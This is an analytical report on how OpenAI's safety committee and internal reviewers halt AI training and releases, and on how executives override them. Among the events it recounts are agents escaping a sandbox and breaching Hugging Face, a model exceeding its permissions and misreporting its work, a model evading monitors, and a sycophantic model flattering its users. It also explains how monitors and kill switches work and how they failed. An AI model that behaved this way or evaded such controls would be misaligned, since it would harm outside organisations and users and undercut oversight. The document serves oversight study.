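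### Two formal requests for delay

In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential. In May 2026, he testified in Musk v. Altman, in which OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk accused the company's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Kolter said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live.

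According to the trial transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee caused delays "many other times" by asking for information or more data before its final review. Kolter also testified that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

This is the best public evidence that the SSC can hold up a release in practice. The requests for information may matter more than the two formal requests. They were more frequent, and they suggest that the company usually waits for the committee to finish its review, whatever default the unpublished contract sets. They also make it easy to slow a release, because nobody has to declare the model unsafe.

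The committee's effect is hard to judge, however, because the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long or why. A two-day wait for a missing test result and a two-month wait for a repair would both count as delays. The testimony also can't show what would happen if the company refused to comply, because it apparently never did. Kolter was describing his own committee at a trial about whether OpenAI had kept to its mission, so he had some reason to present it as effective. But he was under oath, and his claim was modest and specific.

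### The release of GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first Critical model, was an obvious case for the SSC. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The company said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks to strengthen them. It launched the model on 3 September.

Astra raised several safety concerns for a board committee to examine. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, the model was better aligned than its predecessor but harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, and it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

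Neither announcement mentions the SSC. Under OpenAI's 2024 rules, the company's leaders should have briefed the committee on Astra, and under the 2025 agreements the committee could have stopped the release. It is unclear whether the committee approved the model, asked for any of the delay or only received a briefing. By contrast, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the SSC had reviewed the launch criteria and safety results for o1, a much less capable model. OpenAI's silence about the committee's role in Astra's release means that the release is not evidence of the committee's power, but it doesn't show that anyone bypassed the committee.

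### What the critics found missing

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain reviewed how well OpenAI had kept its promises to the attorneys general. It rated OpenAI compliant on the SSC's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony. Its main concern was whether the committee had the time, staff and independence to use that power well.

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. The foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive. Kolter testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Lopatto and Field, but those people work for the company that the SSC is supposed to check.

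OpenAI has little excuse for any shortage, because paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to give the foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. Not For Private Gain questions whether the foundation sees oversight as its job. It cites testimony in which Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". But Taylor was answering a question about safety research, so his remark is weaker evidence about the SSC than the lack of staff is.

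At the time of the review, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. David Vélez and Robin Vince joined both boards in July 2026, and each runs a company that is a significant customer of OpenAI. The overlap between the boards weakens the contract behind the SSC's approval right, because if the company broke it, the foundation's directors would have to enforce it against a board made up almost entirely of themselves.

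Not For Private Gain also wants OpenAI to publish the contract and the 2024 resolution, and to explain what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. That definition determines what the SSC can refuse. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee reviewed the company's Pentagon contract. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in, although OpenAI has said the SSC is overseeing the investigation.

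Not For Private Gain gave the review's harshest rating, "potentially noncompliant", to the duty to consider only the mission, among other commitments. It based this rating largely on the year's security incidents. The incidents suggest that OpenAI was careless, but they don't show that directors put shareholders' interests first, since people who care only about safety can also misjudge a risk. The complaints about staffing and secrecy have better support. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

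The SSC also depends on employees being willing to report problems. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment teams, they told the committee in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If they are right, the committee will hear less from the people likely to notice a danger first.

### Christiano's appointment and the outstanding commitments

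The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He is also a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates advanced models.

Christiano is unusually frank about the risks for a director of an AI developer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 15 per cent over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. His appointment gives the SSC a second technical expert and makes it more likely that someone will ask difficult questions, but it doesn't give the committee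 any staff.

Under the recusal in the foundation's announcement, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government role. The government therefore loses his help with evaluations, but he can still take part in the SSC's decisions about OpenAI's models.

The agreements also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who serves only on the foundation's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that Christiano was joining both boards, but according to the foundation's own announcement, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He and Kolter are therefore the two separate directors that Delaware required. California's wording differs slightly, calling for "at least one current NFP director" (NFP stands for the nonprofit) besides the SSC's chair. OpenAI met that requirement if "current" means serving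 when the deadline arrives, but Christiano would not count if it meant already on the board in October 2025.

The company also promised to publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026, more than 13 months after the restructuring. The memorandum sets no exact date for the first report, so OpenAI could argue that it isn't late. Until the report appears, Kolter's testimony remains the main public record of how the SSC has used its power.

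### What a power to replace the chief executive is worth

A board can try to control releases by choosing who runs the company instead of ruling on each release. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being consistently candid with them. They had the legal authority to do so, but within days more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. Altman was back in charge by 22 November, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats. One was Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. WIRED's *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* describes her part in the dismissal as a move that backfired. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, stayed on the board and later joined its Safety and Security Committee (SSC).

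The directors also had trouble finding out what the company was doing. Toner testified in Musk v. Altman that she learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She said this didn't surprise her because she was used to the board not being well informed. Altman told the court that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he had not tried to deceive the board (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

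WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated Sam Altman's dismissal for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that concerns about product safety had not caused it. The episode is therefore only indirect evidence about safety disputes, but it shows that a board can have full legal power over a chief executive and still lose if the staff and the main investor side with the executive.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can probably use its power to halt a release more easily than the board can use its power to dismiss Altman. Employees and investors have less reason to revolt over a single halted release, because employees keep their jobs and their leader, and investors lose a few weeks of sales.

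### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly, so they have less financial reason to favour a launch than ordinary shareholders do. But the trust can't veto a release. It can only choose directors, who can instruct or replace the chief executive.

Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public added a second power alongside the trust, held by the company's seven co-founders. Fortune reports that a holding company belonging to them has a single share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's choice of directors, which leaves public shareholders with almost no control. The co-founders keep their voting power until fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no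 end date, but it can be amended.

The founders' votes could help safety, because outside shareholders could not outvote them if they wanted to delay a profitable model. OpenAI's shareholders, by contrast, can remove some of its directors. But the chief executive, Dario Amodei, is one of the seven founders, so if the trust's directors ever had to restrain him, they would be opposing someone who shares control of most of the company's other votes. They might also face a staff revolt like the one that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023.

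A trust like Anthropic's could also struggle to act in time. Suppose Alder's developer had one, and the trustees learned about the flaw ten days before launch. They would have to persuade the directors to intervene or replace those who refused, and the new majority would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive. A committee with the SSC's powers could order the halt itself.

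## When internal reviewers have stopped training or held back a release

In June 2026, OpenAI's security staff traced suspicious activity to AI agents taking a test, and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents taking the same test broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI has since halted its own work several times and publicly described most of these halts. Readers can use these accounts to ask who raised each concern, who ordered each halt, what work stopped and what allowed it to restart.

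### The test that carried on

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI turns off some safeguards during the test to see what a model can really do, and relies on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to contain the agents.

The first warning came in late May, when an internal team noticed an agent in training using an unauthorised message board and some internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI admits to weaknesses in how it escalated early signs like these.

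On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about activity inside the research network. Responders linked it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a shared server to exchange messages and move through the network. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the on-call staff then "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff "determined" this. The word "advised" implies that somebody else made the decision, but the technical report's account of that day names nobody else.

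The agents kept using the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day responders opened a security incident, found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the server, and took it offline. They withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw they had found and rebuilt the server. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems.

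OpenAI briefly stopped its cybersecurity evaluations in early July, but it was wrong to restart them once responders had closed the hole they knew about. The responders had not found out why agents with separate tasks were working together. The leaders in charge of the response did not know that the message board existed, although responders had identified it eight days earlier and another team had seen signs of it in May.

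Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the break-in by itself, since the agents that escaped in July were taking later tests and used a different flaw. But a halt would have given the staff time to investigate and a reason to tell somebody senior. OpenAI now accepts that it reacted too slowly. It writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day that they "should have".

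The main outside review of the incident is a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations. It does not cover the June decision because OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

### Ten days to find every copy

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert, and this time the company stopped the active ExploitGym runs shortly after it began investigating. On 20 July it found evidence connecting its agents to Hugging Face's incident and blocked all further ExploitGym runs.

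Stopping the model took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down every job that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, and it had locked away their weights. Two days later, it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, staff found and shut down one more copy from the same family. OpenAI had no quick way to see everywhere the models were running, so even a clear order from the chief executive would have taken days to carry out in full.

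The July response suggests that OpenAI's staff could stop an evaluation once they thought it was necessary. However, in the technical report, OpenAI promises to clarify "decision rights" over pausing or ending an activity, isolating systems, notifying outsiders and approving a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew who held those rights.

### The pause announced in August

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. This was the first time the company had paused any of its development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

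The Hugging Face break-in was only part of the reason. On 7 August, OpenAI had said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical cybersecurity capabilities, so it would pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements and slow Astra's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI applied the Preparedness Framework's clause on Critical models before it was certain that Astra had crossed the threshold, which is earlier than the clause strictly requires. But the clause refers to halting further development, and OpenAI continued the Astra training that already met the new requirements.

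Different work stopped for different lengths of time:

- Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI paused research jobs in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It restored a limited way of running code fairly quickly, then cleared the remaining jobs one at a time.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and gets a reward for succeeding.
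- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. The run had still not started on 26 August.

Other research and work on customer products went on throughout, as Forlini reports.

The conditions for restarting were partly technical. Jobs had to move to more isolated environments, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first. For the largest run, the company also wanted more evidence that its models were aligned. It did not publish a standard for how much evidence would be enough, which leaves room to argue for or against restarting.

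OpenAI said the pause came at great cost and delayed its research, although it gave no total. Its announcement does not name anyone who recommended, opposed or ordered the pause. Pachocki, the chief scientist, defended it to reporters and called for ways to coordinate such slowdowns between companies and countries. The public evidence therefore shows that leaders supported a pause, but not what the safety staff could have done if those leaders had refused.

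### Thirty minutes to dismiss an alarm

On 27 June, the evaluation would continue unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI's August rule reverses this default for likely critical breaches. When monitors detect one, teams should pause the work unless they can dismiss the alarm within 30 minutes.

The teams' 30 minutes start only when they receive the alarm. OpenAI aims to send it within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern, so an agent could keep working for about an hour after detection even if everybody follows the rule. The people who receive the alarm are allowed to end the experiment themselves. In August, OpenAI was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded, and it wants severe problems to eventually trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

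OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. A research team short of computing power has a reason to want fewer jobs monitored, so it matters that the rule covers whole classes of training and testing instead of letting each team choose.

OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from July to check whether its new monitors would have helped. They would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped the sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have been plenty of time to stop the run. However, OpenAI had improved the monitors using lessons from the same incident, so they should do well on this replay. And the responders on 27 June had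 two weeks' warning but let the test continue. An earlier alarm is most useful when the people who receive it must stop the run unless they can explain the alarm.

### A failed stop in September

The rule applied to a real incident on 20 September. An agent in training, which should have had no access to the live internet, found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a human began reviewing it three minutes later.

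The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. OpenAI said this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped", as quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer acknowledged the alert.

That is five times the 30 minutes allowed for the most serious alarms. OpenAI's account, as reported in the press, does not make clear whether the monitor gave this alert the highest priority. If it did, the responders broke the rule a month after the company announced it. If it didn't, the monitor rated a model's unauthorised contact with the internet as less than a critical breach, and the rule covers less than it appears to. In either case, people waited for an automated system to act and were unsure whether to act themselves when it failed.

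OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and use of tools for its most capable models. It explained why in a report quoted at length in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The safety case for the run had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet, and on monitors detecting any attempt that succeeded. The monitors had worked, but the model had been able to reach the internet.

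Of OpenAI's documented halts, this one depended most on a written argument, the safety case. Because the safety case gave the reason for allowing the run, a worried reviewer only had to point out that the reason no longer held. That is much easier than persuading colleagues that a model is dangerous because it asked a chatbot 18 questions after an initial test about the capital of France, and it depends less on the reviewer's seniority. The safety case did not stop the other models by itself, however. OpenAI "subsequently decided" to extend the halt to them, and it did not say who made that decision.

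The conditions for restarting were also better than in July. OpenAI had to confirm that it had closed the gap and carry out further attacks on its own system to look for others. It added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the agent's access. It decided never to resume training the model involved, even though the training had correctly penalised its behaviour. Training of the other models resumed on 1 October without an internet connection, according to *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, published by the Russian news site The Insider.

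### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, the central system for stopping research jobs. It addresses two of the problems described above, the copies that staff could not find in July and the automatic stop that failed in September. Suppose that Alder's developer had the same system, and a researcher wanted Alder to work as an agent on a set of programming tasks. The job would go through these steps:

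1. The researcher's program registers the job, which must have an approved safety case, and receives a job identifier.
2. Whenever the job needs output from Alder, it sends the identifier to the inference engine (the software that runs the model), which checks with Control Room that the job still has permission.
3. If a monitor or a member of staff decides to stop the job, Control Room receives an order with the identifier and records the job as terminated.
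4. The engine refuses the job's next request. So does every other engine, so the job cannot switch to a different model.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the researcher's own program may keep running after this. But the program gets no more output from the model, so an agent cannot choose its next action.

The process takes up to 35 seconds because the engines handle so many requests that they briefly store permissions instead of checking them for every request. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. The engines refuse all requests if Control Room fails or somebody disables it. At the time of the announcement, this protection covered all research on OpenAI's most advanced models, and the company expected to extend it to the rest within days. OpenAI also searches continuously for engines that somebody has started without Control Room,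 by accident or on purpose, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*.

Control Room covers research, not the separate systems through which customers use OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it can already withdraw those models quickly, but Diario TI notes that the company does not say how long this takes.

The 35 seconds also leave out the slowest part of the process. They start when Control Room receives an order, so they don't include the time it takes a monitor to notice a problem or people to decide what to do. In September, detection and the start of human review took at most 18 minutes, and the decision and manual shutdown took two and a half hours. Control Room might have made the automatic stop work that day. If the automatic stop had failed again, the confused responders could have carried out a shutdown faster, but they would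 have been just as unsure whether to order one. On 27 June the responders advised letting the run continue, so a faster way to stop it would have changed nothing.

Control Room gives OpenAI a way to stop a job, but it is unclear from public descriptions whether a safety reviewer may stop one over the research team's objection, or who may approve restarting it. If the research manager can restart the job the same afternoon, the reviewer can delay it by only a few hours.

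### Models held back from users

In late September, OpenAI decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model did not keep well enough to the scope and permissions of its tasks and fell short in how it told users about the work it had done, in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and stopping it from giving up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models.

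Neither failing is among the three kinds of capability the Preparedness Framework tracks, although a model that exceeds its permissions could weaken the safeguards the framework requires. OpenAI was applying a broader standard, which Jain called an "extremely high bar" for safety and alignment. It is encouraging that the company held back a model for problems well short of mass deaths. But the standard has no published threshold, so OpenAI could easily relax it, and outsiders could not tell if the company held the next model to a slightly lower bar.

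The decision was probably easier than most. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only weeks before, so customers already had a very capable model. A model that does things nobody asked for and then describes its work badly is also a poor product, so the safety and sales staff may well have wanted the same thing. Jain's role in explaining the decision suggests that the safety team's findings mattered, but CBS News does not report who made the decision or whether the SAG or the SSC took part.

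OpenAI has also withdrawn a model from its own staff. The model could work on open-ended tasks for long periods, and OpenAI says the model's work led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the same persistence led it to take actions its users had not authorised. OpenAI noticed this during a limited internal rollout and stopped access. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to behave better on long tasks, rebuilt parts of its monitoring and restored limited access.

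Before doing so, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged all those it missed to be minor. This is a clear restart test that a reviewer can check, but it covers only failures OpenAI had already seen. In July, the company had restarted its evaluations after fixing a known flaw, and agents found another within a day. The attacks OpenAI required before restarting in October were a better safeguard against that mistake.

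Anthropic held back a release in a different way in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations but not to the public. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the restriction gave defenders a chance to repair some of them first. Anthropic chose this restriction itself, whereas the US government ordered it to withdraw two of its models in June. By August, Anthropic and OpenAI were both releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

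A restricted release is easier for a company to accept than a full halt, because the company can still earn money and learn from how customers use the model. But it removes less of the risk. The selected organisations can misuse the model or lose control of their access, and the company's own staff may still be using it. Restricting access deals with most of the problem if the main danger is that criminals will get hold of the model, but it would do much less if the model might escape during testing.

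Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's August pause, telling Axios that its safeguards prevent the kinds of misbehaviour that might require one. Outsiders will find this claim hard to assess, particularly since Anthropic had disclosed in July that Claude gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during testing. A company that doesn't pause may have better safeguards, or it may have overruled reviewers who asked for a pause.

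### Who gave the orders

OpenAI's accounts usually describe what raised the concern and what was halted, but rarely who gave the order. In the table, "not named" means the published accounts cited above don't identify a person or committee.

| Event in 2026 | What or who raised the concern | Who gave the order | What stopped | What allowed a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert of 27 June | A monitoring tool and the on-call responders | Nobody; the responders advised against stopping | Nothing | No halt to lift |
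| Server failure, 4–7 July | Monitoring systems and responders | Not named | The shared server and cybersecurity evaluations | A rebuilt server with the known flaw blocked |
| Response to the break-in, 19–25 July | A monitoring tool, after Hugging Face had disclosed the intrusion | Not named | ExploitGym, then all use of the main research model | Other jobs returned case by case, under new controls |
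| Pause announced on 18 August | The break-in and tests of Astra | Not named | Two weeks of some reinforcement learning; the largest run for longer | Stronger isolation and monitoring; more evidence of alignment for the largest run |
| September pause | A monitor | Not named | The affected run, then all training, testing and tool use of the most capable models | A confirmed repair and further attacks on the system |
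| GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated; the head of safety systems explained the concerns | Not named | Public release | Not stated |

The gaps in the third column make it hard to tell how much power OpenAI's reviewers have. A pause looks the same to the public whether the safety team had the power to impose it, could only recommend it to the chief executive, or just drafted the announcement after the chief executive had decided. Only a case in which a reviewer stopped leaders who wanted to proceed would show that reviewers can veto a decision rather than just advise on it. None of OpenAI's documented halts is clearly such a case.

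Agreement between leaders and reviewers doesn't prove that the reviewers are weak, either. Leaders who know that a reviewer can refuse may give way early to avoid a formal refusal, and the record would then show no use of the veto, even if it was strong. A company with cautious leaders can therefore have the same list of halts as one with powerful reviewers. The two would behave differently only if the leaders changed or a rival's launch made them less cautious.

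The list is also incomplete. The SSC had formally asked for two delays by May 2026, and the public learned of them only because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. OpenAI has not published figures on how often Control Room has stopped a job, as CIOL notes, or on how many of its alerts were false. A safety team that quietly gets a launch delayed by a week may do more good than one whose halt makes the news, but outsiders will not know about it. Failures also go unreported. OpenAI disclosed the advice of 27 June after agents had broken into another company. If the agents had been caught in the sandbox, that advice would probably have stayed in an internal log, along with any other rejected requests for a halt.

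## How objections are overridden

An override is any step that lets a system go ahead despite a reviewer's objection. In the simplest case, an executive reads the objection and rejects it. Executives can also avoid having to reject an objection by skipping the review, leaving too little time for it, giving other evidence more weight, rewriting the rule or reorganising the reviewers. OpenAI's failure to stop the ExploitGym test in June 2026 was not an override, because the responders themselves advised that the test could continue.

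Most of the documented cases come from OpenAI, partly because many of its former employees and directors have spoken to reporters or testified in court. That doesn't mean OpenAI overrides its reviewers more often than other developers do.

### Going around the review

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review OpenAI's most advanced models before their first release. Microsoft (2023) described the process in a paper for the UK's AI safety summit. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review, and their staff then documented in detail for the board how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. Microsoft also ran its own review of each product built on a model. Microsoft did not explain what would happen if one company went ahead without the joint board's approval.

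In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, on Bing users in India, who did not know which model they were talking to. OpenAI reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft ran it without the board's clearance. The main account comes from a *New Yorker* investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises the investigation.

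OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance, when Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting. Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that the news came from an employee and that Altman had attended the meeting without mentioning the test. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. According to Madhyamam, nobody disclosed the test to OpenAI's leadership at the time, although someone at OpenAI must have known of the plan, since they advised against it.

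Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw at first told the *New York Times* that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. None of these accounts includes Microsoft's reasons for not waiting for approval.

The board was weak because ignoring it had no consequences. Microsoft controlled Bing and could start a test there without the board's approval, and no penalty is known to have followed. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, told the *New Yorker* that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". A joint board needs either a contract that penalizes unapproved tests or technical control over access to the model, like the key held by the head of safety at Alder's developer.

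Outsiders saw signs of the test but could not tell what they meant. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India had apparently come across Microsoft's chatbot months before its launch. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement may well be true of the first tests, but it gave readers no reason to suspect that a later one had used GPT-4. The public learned about the missing approval only in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the *New York Times*.

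### Disputed approvals inside OpenAI

OpenAI's directors also had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told them in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, later found that it had approved only one.

A similar dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released in November 2023. Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's legal team had said the model didn't need to go before the joint board. Windows Central reports that OpenAI's top lawyer contradicted this.

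Murati has since testified, in a video deposition for Musk v. Altman, that Altman wrongly told her the lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. Harrison Dupré does not name the model, but the details match the GPT-4 Turbo dispute.

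Elon Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, Piedmont Exedra reports. Murati's reported testimony is evidence that Altman gave a false reason to skip the review, but not that OpenAI actually skipped it.

Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume the claim was true. Schizer said that a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he had no firsthand knowledge of the facts. But he is right that a good outcome would not excuse the conduct, since nobody could have been confident of that outcome without the review.

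Altman denies being dishonest. Musk's lawyers confronted him with testimony from Murati, Toner and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, 2026). He replied that he disagreed with the witnesses who had portrayed him as dishonest, and called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). This general answer doesn't establish what OpenAI's lawyers had told him about GPT-4 Turbo, and he might have misunderstood them.

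The witnesses against Altman have their own interests. Murati now runs another AI company, and Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss him. But Murati's account is specific, she gave it under penalty of perjury, and it fits the earlier report that OpenAI's lawyer contradicted Altman. Her account is fairly strong evidence that Altman misinformed her, and weaker evidence that he meant to.

The GPT-4 Turbo dispute was about whether the model required review. If an executive can declare a model exempt, reviewers get no chance to object because nobody sends them the model. OpenAI's current framework only partly fixes this, since the SAG can settle doubtful cases only when somebody refers them. The evidence in both disputes consisted of private messages and conversations, which became public mainly because OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and because Musk sued him.

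### Leaving too little time

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. The launch was one of the first big tests of the Preparedness Framework, which the company had published five months earlier. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that the Preparedness team had squeezed its tests into a single week to meet the launch date. One source said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

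The company replied that it "didn't cut corners" on safety but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff. A member of the Preparedness team told the *Post* that a week had been enough to complete the tests, but that the timing was squeezed and the team was rethinking its approach.

In September 2024, Deepa Seetharaman reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI's safety staff had worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results. OpenAI's leaders wanted to launch GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference. The first results, based on incomplete data, suggested that the model was safe enough, but a further analysis after the launch reportedly found that it exceeded OpenAI's internal limit for persuasion.

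OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o (a report on the model's tests and safeguards), however, rated persuasion as borderline medium and the other tracked risks as low. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model rated medium. If the system card is right, the hurried tests reached the correct conclusion. But OpenAI published the card in August, nearly three months after the launch, so outsiders could not check the rating before the release.

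No reviewer is known to have refused to approve GPT-4o, so the case shows how a deadline can weaken a review, not how an executive can override a particular objection. A team that has a week to test a model, and no time to repeat a surprising measurement, will find fewer reasons to object. If a release had to wait until the reviewers finished, a short timetable would mostly hurt the people who want to launch. OpenAI's framework doesn't guarantee that wait, because its leadership can decide without the Safety Advisory Group.

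The pressure on testers seems to have continued. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to assess its newest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. That answer is reasonable for tests a computer can run and score, but less convincing for the slower work of finding dangers nobody has yet written a test for.

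A rushed review is hard to detect from outside because it produces the same documents as a thorough one. Developers publish the results in a system card, but they do not have to disclose how many days the testers had or which checks they dropped, although they could easily do so.

### Letting other evidence outweigh the objection

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By the end of that weekend, OpenAI had changed the model's instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

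The company published an unusually candid account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. Before launch, OpenAI had several kinds of evidence:

- Its automated tests looked good.
- In trials that compared the new version with the old one, the small group of users who received the update seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

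OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and the testers hadn't identified it as the problem. The company chose to go with favourable numbers over a vague concern from a few experts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The choice is understandable, since companies would release very little if any tester's unease could stop an update. But the favourable user trials were poor evidence against this concern, because people tend to like flattery and so should rate a sycophantic model well. OpenAI also thought that the training had partly caused the problem, because the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users' liking for flattery may therefore have both caused the flaw and hidden it in the trials.

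The testers were overruled because whoever made the final decision could weigh the testers' judgement against other evidence, with no rule about how much it should count. OpenAI responded by changing its launch rules so that it would treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to create a test for sycophancy and to let some users try updates early.

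The new rule gives an uneasy tester a much better argument, although OpenAI did not name anyone who could block a launch over others' objections. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, which is consistent with this rule. This is some evidence that OpenAI learned from the mistake, though other developments in the intervening 17 months could also explain the decision.

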